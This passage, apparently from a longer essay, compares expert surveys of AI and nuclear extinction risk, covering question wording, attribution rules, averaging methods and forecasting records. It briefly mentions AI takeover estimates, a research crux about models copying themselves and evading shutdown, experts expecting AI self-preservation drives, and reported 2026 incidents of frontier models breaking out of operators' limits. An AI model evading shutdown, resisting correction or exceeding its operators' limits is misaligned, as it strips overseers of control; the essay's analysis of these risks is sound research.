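Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer researchers to assess each risk carefully, and doubts most respondents did.

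Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complains that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. However, among the randomised versions of the question, the one that named loss of control received the highest estimates, which suggests that specifying a mechanism wouldn't have lowered them.

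Grace replies that people want to know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility, and that at least one survey should include the question. Commentators had often assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried, and a survey can disprove that even if the numbers are poor forecasts. Respondents could also reject the premise. Kauk found that the middle 90% of their answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one in twenty gave zero or a number very close to it.

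Dietterich's point about assumptions applies mainly to the fourth question, which asked about long-run outcomes. That question's mean for extremely bad outcomes was lower than the mean for extinction or disempowerment in the version that assumed nothing about future machines, so the assumption didn't produce an unusually alarming result.

The stronger part of his objection is that a question can suggest a danger deserves a probability above zero, even when zero is an allowed answer, and someone who has never considered the matter may choose a small figure that looks respectable. AI Impacts reports that researchers who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group. This is good evidence for Grace's argument that activists didn't inflate the result. But it also fits Dietterich's suspicion, since people who say they have barely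 thought about a subject are unlikely to have analysed the risk.

Objectionable wording can also change who answers. According to AI Impacts, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few of them left in protest. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and someone like Dietterich would be in this group and so missing from the data. Many of them had probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up, so the resulting bias is likely to be small.

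Asking about nuclear war in the same words as AI would help with the attention problem. If mentioning extinction adds a few points to every answer, it should raise the estimates for both dangers, so the comparison would be less distorted than either estimate alone. It might still raise the AI estimates more, because fewer people have a settled view of AI.

### Takeover, extinction and unstated conditions

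The AI Impacts questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Grace wanted to include every outcome that would effectively end humanity's story, but acknowledges that the combined figure doesn't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and she thinks extinction's share may be low. A newspaper that reports the 5% as the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" is therefore describing a narrower event than the one the researchers were asked about.

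Two researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, have given estimates that show how large the difference could be. Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at roughly 35%. Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction, if AI does take over, at 25%. Together they give

$$0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. Greenblatt's estimate allows a much longer period for extinction to follow, so the 9% is not a ten-year forecast, and the chance that everyone is dead within ten years would be lower. The calculation also joins one person's estimate to another's. Someone who expects takeover to be likely may imagine a different kind of takeover from someone who thinks it rare, with different odds of survival.

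Shlegeris's 35% is the chance of an AI takeover within ten years. A takeover needn't kill ten million people, whereas the experts surveyed in 2024 gave a 5% chance that nuclear war would cause that many deaths by 2045. Ranking the risks by these two numbers would put AI far above nuclear war, but comparing deaths would require knowing how many Shlegeris expects within the ten years.

Some of the most striking personal estimates from autumn 2026 depend on conditions that headlines can easily drop. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) give two estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought effective regulation had an even chance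 of happening and would remove nearly all the danger, his overall estimate would be about 35%.

### When AI starts a nuclear war

A survey could count a nuclear war set off by a faulty AI warning system as a nuclear catastrophe, an AI catastrophe, both or neither.

A nuclear disaster set off by AI counts as a nuclear disaster if researchers classify it by weapon, and as an AI disaster if they classify it by trigger. A "but for" rule, like the one the 2022 tournament used for nuclear deaths, puts it under both headings if researchers apply the rule to each danger, since removing either the weapons or the AI would have prevented the deaths. Researchers can also accidentally exclude a case from both headings. For example, a software fault that fires a missile fits neither definition if the nuclear question covers only wars that leaders begin on purpose and the AI question covers only systems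 that pursue aims of their own.

The choice can change the ranking, as these invented figures show. An expert sees a 2% chance of a nuclear war in which AI plays no part, a 1.5% chance of an AI disaster without nuclear weapons, and a 1% chance of a nuclear war that AI sets off.

| Where the AI-triggered war counts | Nuclear risk | AI risk | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear only | 3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
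| AI only | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Both | 3% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Neither | 2% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

The expert's beliefs are the same in every row, yet AI ranks first in the second row and nuclear war ranks first in the others. Counting the shared wars under both headings or under neither gives the same order, because it treats both sides equally, but it distorts the total, which should be about 4.5%. Counting them under only one heading can change the order, but only when the gap between the two separate risks (half a point here) is smaller than the risk they share.

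The forecasts from the 2024 nuclear survey give a rough idea of how large the shared part might be. The experts saw a 1.3% chance that a state would launch before 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack. They thought such a launch would raise the chance of a war killing ten million people by 2045 from 5% to 15%. Multiplying 1.3% by 15% gives about a 0.2% chance of both the launch and the war. Even if AI caused every such false alarm, counting the resulting wars under AI instead would lower the nuclear figure only from 5% to about 4.8%.

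The same 0.2 points could matter much more to the AI figure. The median LEAP expert gives AI a 0.08% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow. If a third of the wars started by false alarms were that deadly and the panel had left them out, counting them as AI disasters would nearly double that estimate. The attribution rule is therefore likely to matter most for estimates of small, near-term AI risks.

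AI could also lead to nuclear war without a false alarm. A government might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from building a superhuman system, and the rival might respond with nuclear weapons. The war would have been about AI, even though no AI system had malfunctioned or even acted. A rule that counts any catastrophe that would not have happened but for AI might include this war, while a rule about the behaviour of AI systems would not.

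In some questionnaires, the list of causes determines whether a nuclear war counts as AI risk. Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and asked each to choose one of four main causes. Accidents in automated warfare appeared as an example under "AI race", so a nuclear war that began that way would count as AI risk. The models mostly chose loss of control, and the median probability they gave was 10%. That figure is not an independent estimate, because 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and published polls were probably in their training data.

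### A fair pair of questions

Besides matching death tolls and dates, a fair comparison needs matching rules about causes. For the near term, a pair of questions could read:

> What is the probability that a disaster beginning between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035 will kill more than 10 million people within five years, and would have been extremely unlikely if nobody had used nuclear weapons? Include deaths from famine, and count the disaster whatever led to the weapons' use.

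> What is the probability that a disaster will begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035 and kill more than 10 million people within five years? A disaster counts only if it would have been extremely unlikely without the actions, errors or deliberate misuse of AI systems. Deaths from famine are included, and the disaster counts whatever weapon caused the deaths.

Both questions count a nuclear war that begins with an AI system's false alarm. A war over who gets to build advanced AI counts only under the first question, unless an AI system helped cause it. Respondents would then give the probability of a disaster that meets both definitions. If someone answered 3%, 2.5% and 1%, readers could calculate every row of the table above and apply whichever rule they preferred.

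Each person should answer both questions, in random order. An online form could show every answer as a percentage and as "1 in X", which would help people notice a misplaced decimal point. If the organisers supply examples of other risks, they should show the same ones with both questions and include both common and rare events.

A threshold of ten million deaths suits nuclear war better than the AI scenarios people fear most, so researchers should also ask the same respondents how likely each risk is to kill a tenth of humanity or cause extinction. They should ask about human disempowerment separately. If they want respondents to assume rapid AI progress, they should state that assumption in both the AI and nuclear questions, since such progress could also change the chance of nuclear war.

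## Averaging answers that differ by factors of thousands

Survey organisers have to reduce many answers to one or two figures. The method hardly matters when the answers are close together, but answers about human extinction are so far apart that the choice of average can change a group's estimate twentyfold, and can sometimes change which danger ranks highest.

### The range behind a single figure

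The 2022 tournament collected 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 and 161 of extinction from nuclear weapons. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* summarises them as yearly risks. The figures below are those yearly risks converted back to cover the whole period. They leave out answers of exactly zero, except in the last row.

| | AI | Nuclear weapons |
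|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | About one in a million | About seven in a million |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 4% |
| Highest answer | 92% | 50% |
| Answers of exactly zero | 7 | 10 |

For AI, the 95th percentile is nearly 400,000 times the 5th. For nuclear weapons it is about 5,600 times.

Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI and eight of the ten for nuclear weapons. They probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with, since nobody can be certain that humanity will survive. But leaving the zeros out makes the 5th percentile higher for nuclear weapons than for AI. When they are included, more than 5% of the nuclear answers are zero, so the nuclear 5th percentile is zero, while the AI one is just above zero.

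The disagreement within each group is also very large. The superforecasters' non-zero answers for AI span about eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), although most of them appear to cluster near zero on an ordinary percentage scale. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' answers are spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

Near-term forecasts vary even more. The AI experts' answers for extinction by 2030 span roughly ten orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' final median for 2030 was one in a million, but one of them initially answered 21.9%. The existential-risk researchers mostly agreed to within a factor of ten or a hundred about 2100, but they were also sharply divided about 2030.

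### How the averages treat extreme answers

Besides the mean and the median, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 10% becomes 1 to 9. To average *n* forecasts, one multiplies their odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability:

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

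For everyday forecasts, the geometric mean of odds gives much the same answer as the mean. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three hurricane models give 10%, 25% and 70%. Their mean is 35% and their geometric mean of odds is 31%.

The gap is much wider for rare events. In October 2022, seven experienced forecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. The highest answer was 1% and the lowest was one in 100 million. The mean is 0.2%, the median 0.1% and the geometric mean of odds 0.02%. Dropping the lowest answer would raise the geometric mean fivefold, to 0.1%. The highest answer accounts for about 70% of the mean.

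A single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from AI models, accepts that result by convention. Analysts who find it absurd need another rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's averaging software replaces each zero with the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers, according to its manual, *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023). For the tournament's AI forecasts, the result is about 0.43% if the analyst drops the seven zeros, 0.30% under the software's rule, and zero if the analyst keeps them. The choice of rule would barely change the arithmetic mean or the median.

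The estimated risk of extinction by 2100 is higher for AI than for nuclear weapons on all three averages, at least when the zeros are dropped. The AI estimate is about ten times the nuclear one on the median and about six times on the other two. The size of the AI risk, unlike this ranking, depends on which average is used.

### The case for each average

The argument for the mean is simplest when exactly one of several experts is right and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the correct probability is then the average of the experts' figures, weighted by the chance that each expert is the right one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a discussion forum post, makes a similar case. It recommends 5.5% when one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and a layperson has no idea whom to trust. The geometric mean of odds would give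 3.2%.

The choice of average matters more when the expert with the lower estimate is extremely confident. If one expert says 10% and the other says one in a billion, the mean is 5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 95,000. A government that couldn't tell which expert was right would be reckless to base its plans on the geometric mean.

The opposing argument favors the geometric mean of odds because it reflects evidence that a risk is very low. Suppose an outsider gives a missile accident a 10% chance, and an engineer who has inspected the system says one in 1,000. If the engineer had said one in 10,000, the mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from about 1% to 0.3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says the method "takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities". Another advantage is that if everyone later learns the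 same fact and agrees how strong it is, averaging before or after they update gives the same result.

That is a good reason to use the geometric mean when the low numbers come from inspection. But in extinction forecasts, the very low numbers are the hardest to check. Nobody has a method for telling whether one in a million or one in a billion is the better figure, and the geometric mean can depend heavily on which one a forecaster happened to write.

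The median doesn't have this problem, since a low answer counts the same however low it is. But a forecaster who has good evidence for an extreme answer can't pull the median towards it either. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default and the mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and suggests the median when there are badly calibrated outliers that can't be removed.

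The geometric mean has only a slightly better track record than the median or the mean. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Dropping the extra weight for recent forecasts raised its error to 0.130, so the weighting mattered more than the formula. The comparison covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it is a poor guide to averaging one in a million with 37%. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which averages repeated forecasts by AI systems, the log-odds version didn't consistently beat the plain mean.

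Sometimes none of the three is right. Suppose two experts both begin at 1%, find separate evidence, and each end up at 10%. Any average of 10% and 10% is 10%, but someone who has seen both pieces of evidence should be more worried than either expert. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for a shared starting probability π:

$$o = o_1\, o_2\, \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} = \frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{9}\times 99 \approx 1.22$$

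Odds of 1.22 to 1 equal a probability of 55%. The formula requires well-calibrated experts with independent evidence, and existential-risk researchers share too many sources for anyone to use it with confidence on their estimates. Surveys also rarely record the starting probabilities it needs.

### Five experts and two rankings

The choice of average can determine which risk ranks higher. In an invented example, five experts estimate the chance that AI will kill at least ten million people by 2035, and the chance that nuclear war will do so.

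| Expert | AI | Nuclear war | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.5% | Nuclear war |
| B | 0.1% | 0.8% | Nuclear war |
| C | 0.5% | 1% | Nuclear war |
| D | 10% | 1% | AI |
| E | 40% | 2% | AI |

The mean is 10.1% for AI and 1.1% for nuclear war, which makes AI look about nine times as dangerous. The median is 0.5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, which reverses the order. The geometric mean of odds also puts nuclear war ahead, but narrowly, at 0.96% compared with 0.81% for AI. Three of the five experts consider nuclear war the greater risk.

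Changing one expert's answer shows how secure each figure is:

| AI estimate | As given | If A says one in a billion | If E says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.81% | 0.08% | 1.16% |

If E says 80%, the geometric mean of odds becomes higher for AI than for nuclear war, even though no expert has changed their mind about which danger is greater. In the original answers, E's estimate accounts for about four-fifths of the arithmetic mean for AI.

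### Why surveys should release paired answers

Even with complete lists of answers, we may not be able to tell how many people rank AI above nuclear war unless we know which answers came from the same person. Suppose five people give AI 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the answers for nuclear war are 1.5%, 2.5%, 3.5%, 4.5% and 5.5%. If both lists are in the same order, all five people rank nuclear war higher. But the person who gave AI 1% might have given nuclear war 5.5%, and each of the others might have given nuclear war half a point less than AI. Then four of the five rank AI higher. In both cases, the mean and median are the same, and both are higher for nuclear war.

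The average gap between each person's two answers always equals the gap between the two means, so it can be calculated without knowing which answers came from the same person. This is not always true of medians or head counts.

Unpaired results still set some limits. If 40% of respondents put AI above 5%, and 30% put nuclear war above 5%, the share who put at least one of them above 5% must be between 40% and 70%. Tammet and colleagues give the same bounds for the probability that at least one of two events happens. That range is too wide to be very useful, and the organisers could easily replace it with the exact share, because they have every respondent's form.

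Outsiders should be able to do the count themselves for the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code, *xpt-lib*, include the forecasts, anonymous user IDs and each expert's specialty. The institute gives dates but not exact times, to protect the forecasters' identities. Where a group is so small that anonymous answers might identify someone, organisers could publish only how many people, for each outcome and date, rank AI higher, rank nuclear war higher or give the two equal odds.

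### When the middle is empty

Sometimes the answers cluster around two values. Suppose 50 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another 50 put it at 20%. The mean and median are both about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.6%, but none of the 100 people gave either figure. Adding one more person would move the median to 20% or 0.1%, depending on which group they joined.

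Calling 10% the consensus would badly mislead a government by suggesting that experts broadly agree on a moderate risk, when half think the danger is remote and half think it is an emergency. A better report would give each group's size, median and main reasons. The institute did something like this in its follow-up to the tournament, reporting the concerned side and the sceptics separately. The national security survey could have done the same for its question about AI operating outside human control.

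A chart of the answers can show two peaks even when there aren't two camps, because answers cluster at round numbers even if opinion varies gradually. In a group as small as the tournament's nuclear specialists, a gap in the middle could easily be chance. It helps to plot the answers on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, with zeros in a separate column, and to check whether the supposed camps also differ on something else, such as when they expect human-level AI.

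Pooling groups can cause a milder version of the problem. The tournament's overall median for extinction from AI was 1%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. That median depends partly on how many people the organisers recruited from each group, which has nothing to do with the risk.

### Which figure to use

The mean is usually the right choice for estimating expected losses, such as the number of deaths a policy might prevent, because expected losses rise in proportion to probability. The median can leave out most of the danger. *metaculus and medians* describes a forecast of monkeypox infections whose median was about 250,000 but whose mean was more than 1.7 million, because the forecast allowed for a small chance of a huge outbreak. Reports that use the mean for AI risk should also state how much of it comes from the highest few answers, and whether the people who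 gave them deserve equal weight.

Analysts who want the risk over a different period should convert each answer to that period before averaging. Suppose two experts put the yearly risk of a disaster at 10% and 0.1%. The mean is 5.05% a year, a rate neither expert believes in, and it would make a disaster within 50 years 92.5% likely. If each answer is converted first, the experts' 50-year risks are 99.5% and 4.9%, and their mean is 52%.

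The median is better for describing a typical expert, and *My current best guess* recommends reporting it with the number of respondents and the 10th and 90th percentiles. But the median shouldn't be used to calculate expected deaths.

A survey report should measure agreement separately from the average, for example by giving the share of respondents whose answers fall within a factor of ten of the median. In the five-expert example, all five are within that range for nuclear war but only two are for AI. To support a claim that most experts consider one danger greater than the other, a report should compare each expert's two answers and publish how many rated that danger higher.

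## Why informed people still disagree, and whether forecasting records help

Averaging two camps' forecasts doesn't show why they differ or whether one deserves more trust. The camps may not have heard each other's best arguments, the sceptics may not know the subject, or one side may have a better forecasting record. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, though mostly on AI.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

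Critics of the 2022 tournament complained that its participants had too little time to argue about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it worked together to find out what would change their minds.

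Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The organisers found the concerned participants mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and looked for people likely to answer above 10%. They therefore built a large gap between the two groups' forecasts into the study, so its results can't show how common either view is.

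The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Extinction counted, and so did a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Disempowerment that left a large and productive population alive wouldn't count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out.

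Each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%, so the dispute wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive on remote islands.

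### What would close the gap

Participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

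| | Chance of such a finding | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

An alarming finding would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely more worried. The gap would narrow only if 2030 passed without such a finding. If the finding is given a compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap is about 21.7 percentage points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%.

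Even that small reduction depends on the compromise probability. By Yael's own figures, the expected risk after the question is settled is

$$0.315 \times 30.5\% + 0.685 \times 19.4\% \approx 22.9\%$$

which is what Yael believes already. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to be reassuring on average, or they would be less worried now. The expected convergence comes from Yael thinking the finding more likely than the compromise figure allows. The incidents of July and August 2026, when frontier models broke out of their operators' limits, bear on this crux but don't settle it, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

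Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. War between major powers is a crux that links the AI dispute to the nuclear one. The concerned group's median would rise to 40% if two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia were formally at war for a year. The concerned group gave such a war an 11.5% chance by 2030, compared with the sceptics' 2%.

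These conditional forecasts are shaky. Participants considered a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe in that scenario at 37%. In a later round, with about an hour to think, the median was 17%, which is lower than their estimate before they considered the scenario.

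### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came closer to agreeing when the question covered more outcomes and a longer period. The organisers asked whether AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or lower people's average rating of their own lives to below four out of ten.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
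| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Its median for this wider set of outcomes was less than five times the sceptics' by the same date, and only a third higher over the thousand years. Measured as a ratio, most of the disagreement is about how bad the outcome would be, and much of the rest is about timing. In percentage points, however, the gap by 2100 grows from 20 to 27 when the set of outcomes is widened.

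Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some tasks would still need people and that robotics and adoption would advance slowly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether displacement would include people choosing to defer to AI advisers that served their interests. Different answers to that question may explain some of the 405-year gap.

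The forecasters started from different assumptions. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned forecasters pointed to the large mammals that vanished after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. These assumptions can produce very different numbers from similar-looking arguments. If disaster requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening, the risk is 3%. If survival requires five conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the risk is 67%.

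### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Some researchers suspect that AI experts who dismiss the danger haven't studied it. Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives this some support. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

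The clusters describe which answers tend to go together, and many people gave answers from more than one. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many of the experts didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. For instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on, 63% had never heard the term or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise systems more capable than people, and 33% for the alignment problem itself. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

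People who knew these ideas were only slightly more concerned. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The differences were larger for some specific beliefs. For example, only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

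Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, because people who knew fewer AI safety terms were more likely to say the risks are overstated. The same correlation would appear if worried people read about AI safety because they are worried. Safety researchers, most of them recruited through one fellowship, made up about 9% of the sample, and they both knew the terms and rejected the claim that risks are overstated. Including them would produce a negative correlation even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else, so recalculating the correlation without them would help. It is also possible that people who enjoy abstract arguments are more likely both to read this literature and to be persuaded by it.

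An experiment can separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings (three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article) and found no statistically significant effect on their beliefs. But only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading if evenly divided, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also a poor test of how knowing a subject affects beliefs.

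The adversarial collaboration gave people far more exposure to the arguments, and its sceptics barely changed their forecasts after a median of 80 hours, so ignorance can't explain their views. However, they were chosen partly because they had already defended low forecasts through a four-month tournament, and an AI researcher who has never heard the arguments might react differently. The large AI Impacts survey gives another reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains scepticism, because researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. Unfamiliarity probably explains some scepticism among AI researchers, but the evidence doesn't support dismissing sceptics as uninformed.

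### How the tournament's forecasts have fared

A record of accurate forecasts might settle who deserves more trust if knowledge can't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts on 38 questions with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

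| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The typical superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030. Multiplying the experts' advantage across all four rows gives odds of about 65 to one in their favour. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but all four depend on how fast AI improved. If we treat them as a single result, they favour the experts by about three to one.

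Experts did worse than superforecasters on two climate technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while experts had expected 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for these climate technologies.

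Across all the questions, the best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations near zero between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100. This weakens the tournament's earlier tentative evidence, from reciprocal scores, that better forecasters worry less, and it doesn't support the opposite claim either.

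The AI results are still a reason to doubt the superforecasters' expectation that AI wouldn't be dangerous by 2030, but not their view of how likely a dangerous system would be to kill people. Another test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

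Three years is a short test for people making claims about 2050 or 2100. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports a longer test, which scored forecasts that specialists and other educated people made in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those asked in 1997 also forecast changes to national borders.

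The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower scores are better. Across all periods, nuclear proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they weren't predicting proliferation indiscriminately. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where they averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092.

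Expertise can improve forecasts over 25 years, at least on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow changes with known warning signs to give forecasters a fair chance. The samples included only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the results can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, as forecasts of catastrophe require.

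In 1997, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Group | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The specialists scored better on the first two periods because they gave lower probabilities and no one used a nuclear weapon. For 2047 and 2097, the groups nearly agree, so knowing which group has the better record doesn't help narrow the forecast.

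People who saw deterrence as more robust tended to give lower 100-year forecasts. The correlation was −0.77, which accounts for about 60% of the variation. People who thought deterrence was fragile also counted more moments when the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear. Forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread had almost no relation to forecasts of their use, so skill at forecasting proliferation may not carry over to forecasting war.

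### Why a good record is weak evidence about catastrophes

A forecaster can build a good record only on events that happen fairly often or whose outcomes are known soon. In a project that compared superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned before the tournament began that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcomes are hard to find.

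As with the nuclear record since 1945, a few years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence of whose forecast was better. If none occurs by 2030, the tournament's medians (0.01% from superforecasters and 0.35% from AI experts) favour the superforecasters by

$$\frac{1 - 0.0001}{1 - 0.0035} \approx 1.003$$

to one, which is next to nothing. If one does occur, it favours the experts by 35 to one, but too late to be of much use. The 1997 forecasts have the same pattern. Twenty-five years without nuclear use favoured the specialists by less than 1.1 to one, while a nuclear attack in the first ten would have favoured the others by 2.6 to one.

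Scoring rules can also reward complacency for a long time, because someone who always predicts no change will outscore most rivals until a major change occurs. Tetlock and colleagues warn that when specialists have dismissed a danger more readily than other people, a sudden shock will cost the best forecasters their top rankings. They recommend logarithmic scoring for such events because it penalizes forecasters far more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

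The events in a forecaster's record may also have different causes from the catastrophe in question. Election forecasters can draw on hundreds of earlier elections. Whether an AI system will resist correction once it can do so successfully depends on how that system works, and a good election forecaster may know nothing about that. Records are more useful for the parts of a forecast that resemble past questions. An outsider could reasonably trust AI specialists a little more on the speed of AI progress, and proliferation specialists a little more on which country will build a nuclear bomb next, without trusting either group on the chance of extinction.

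### How far to move towards an equally informed opponent

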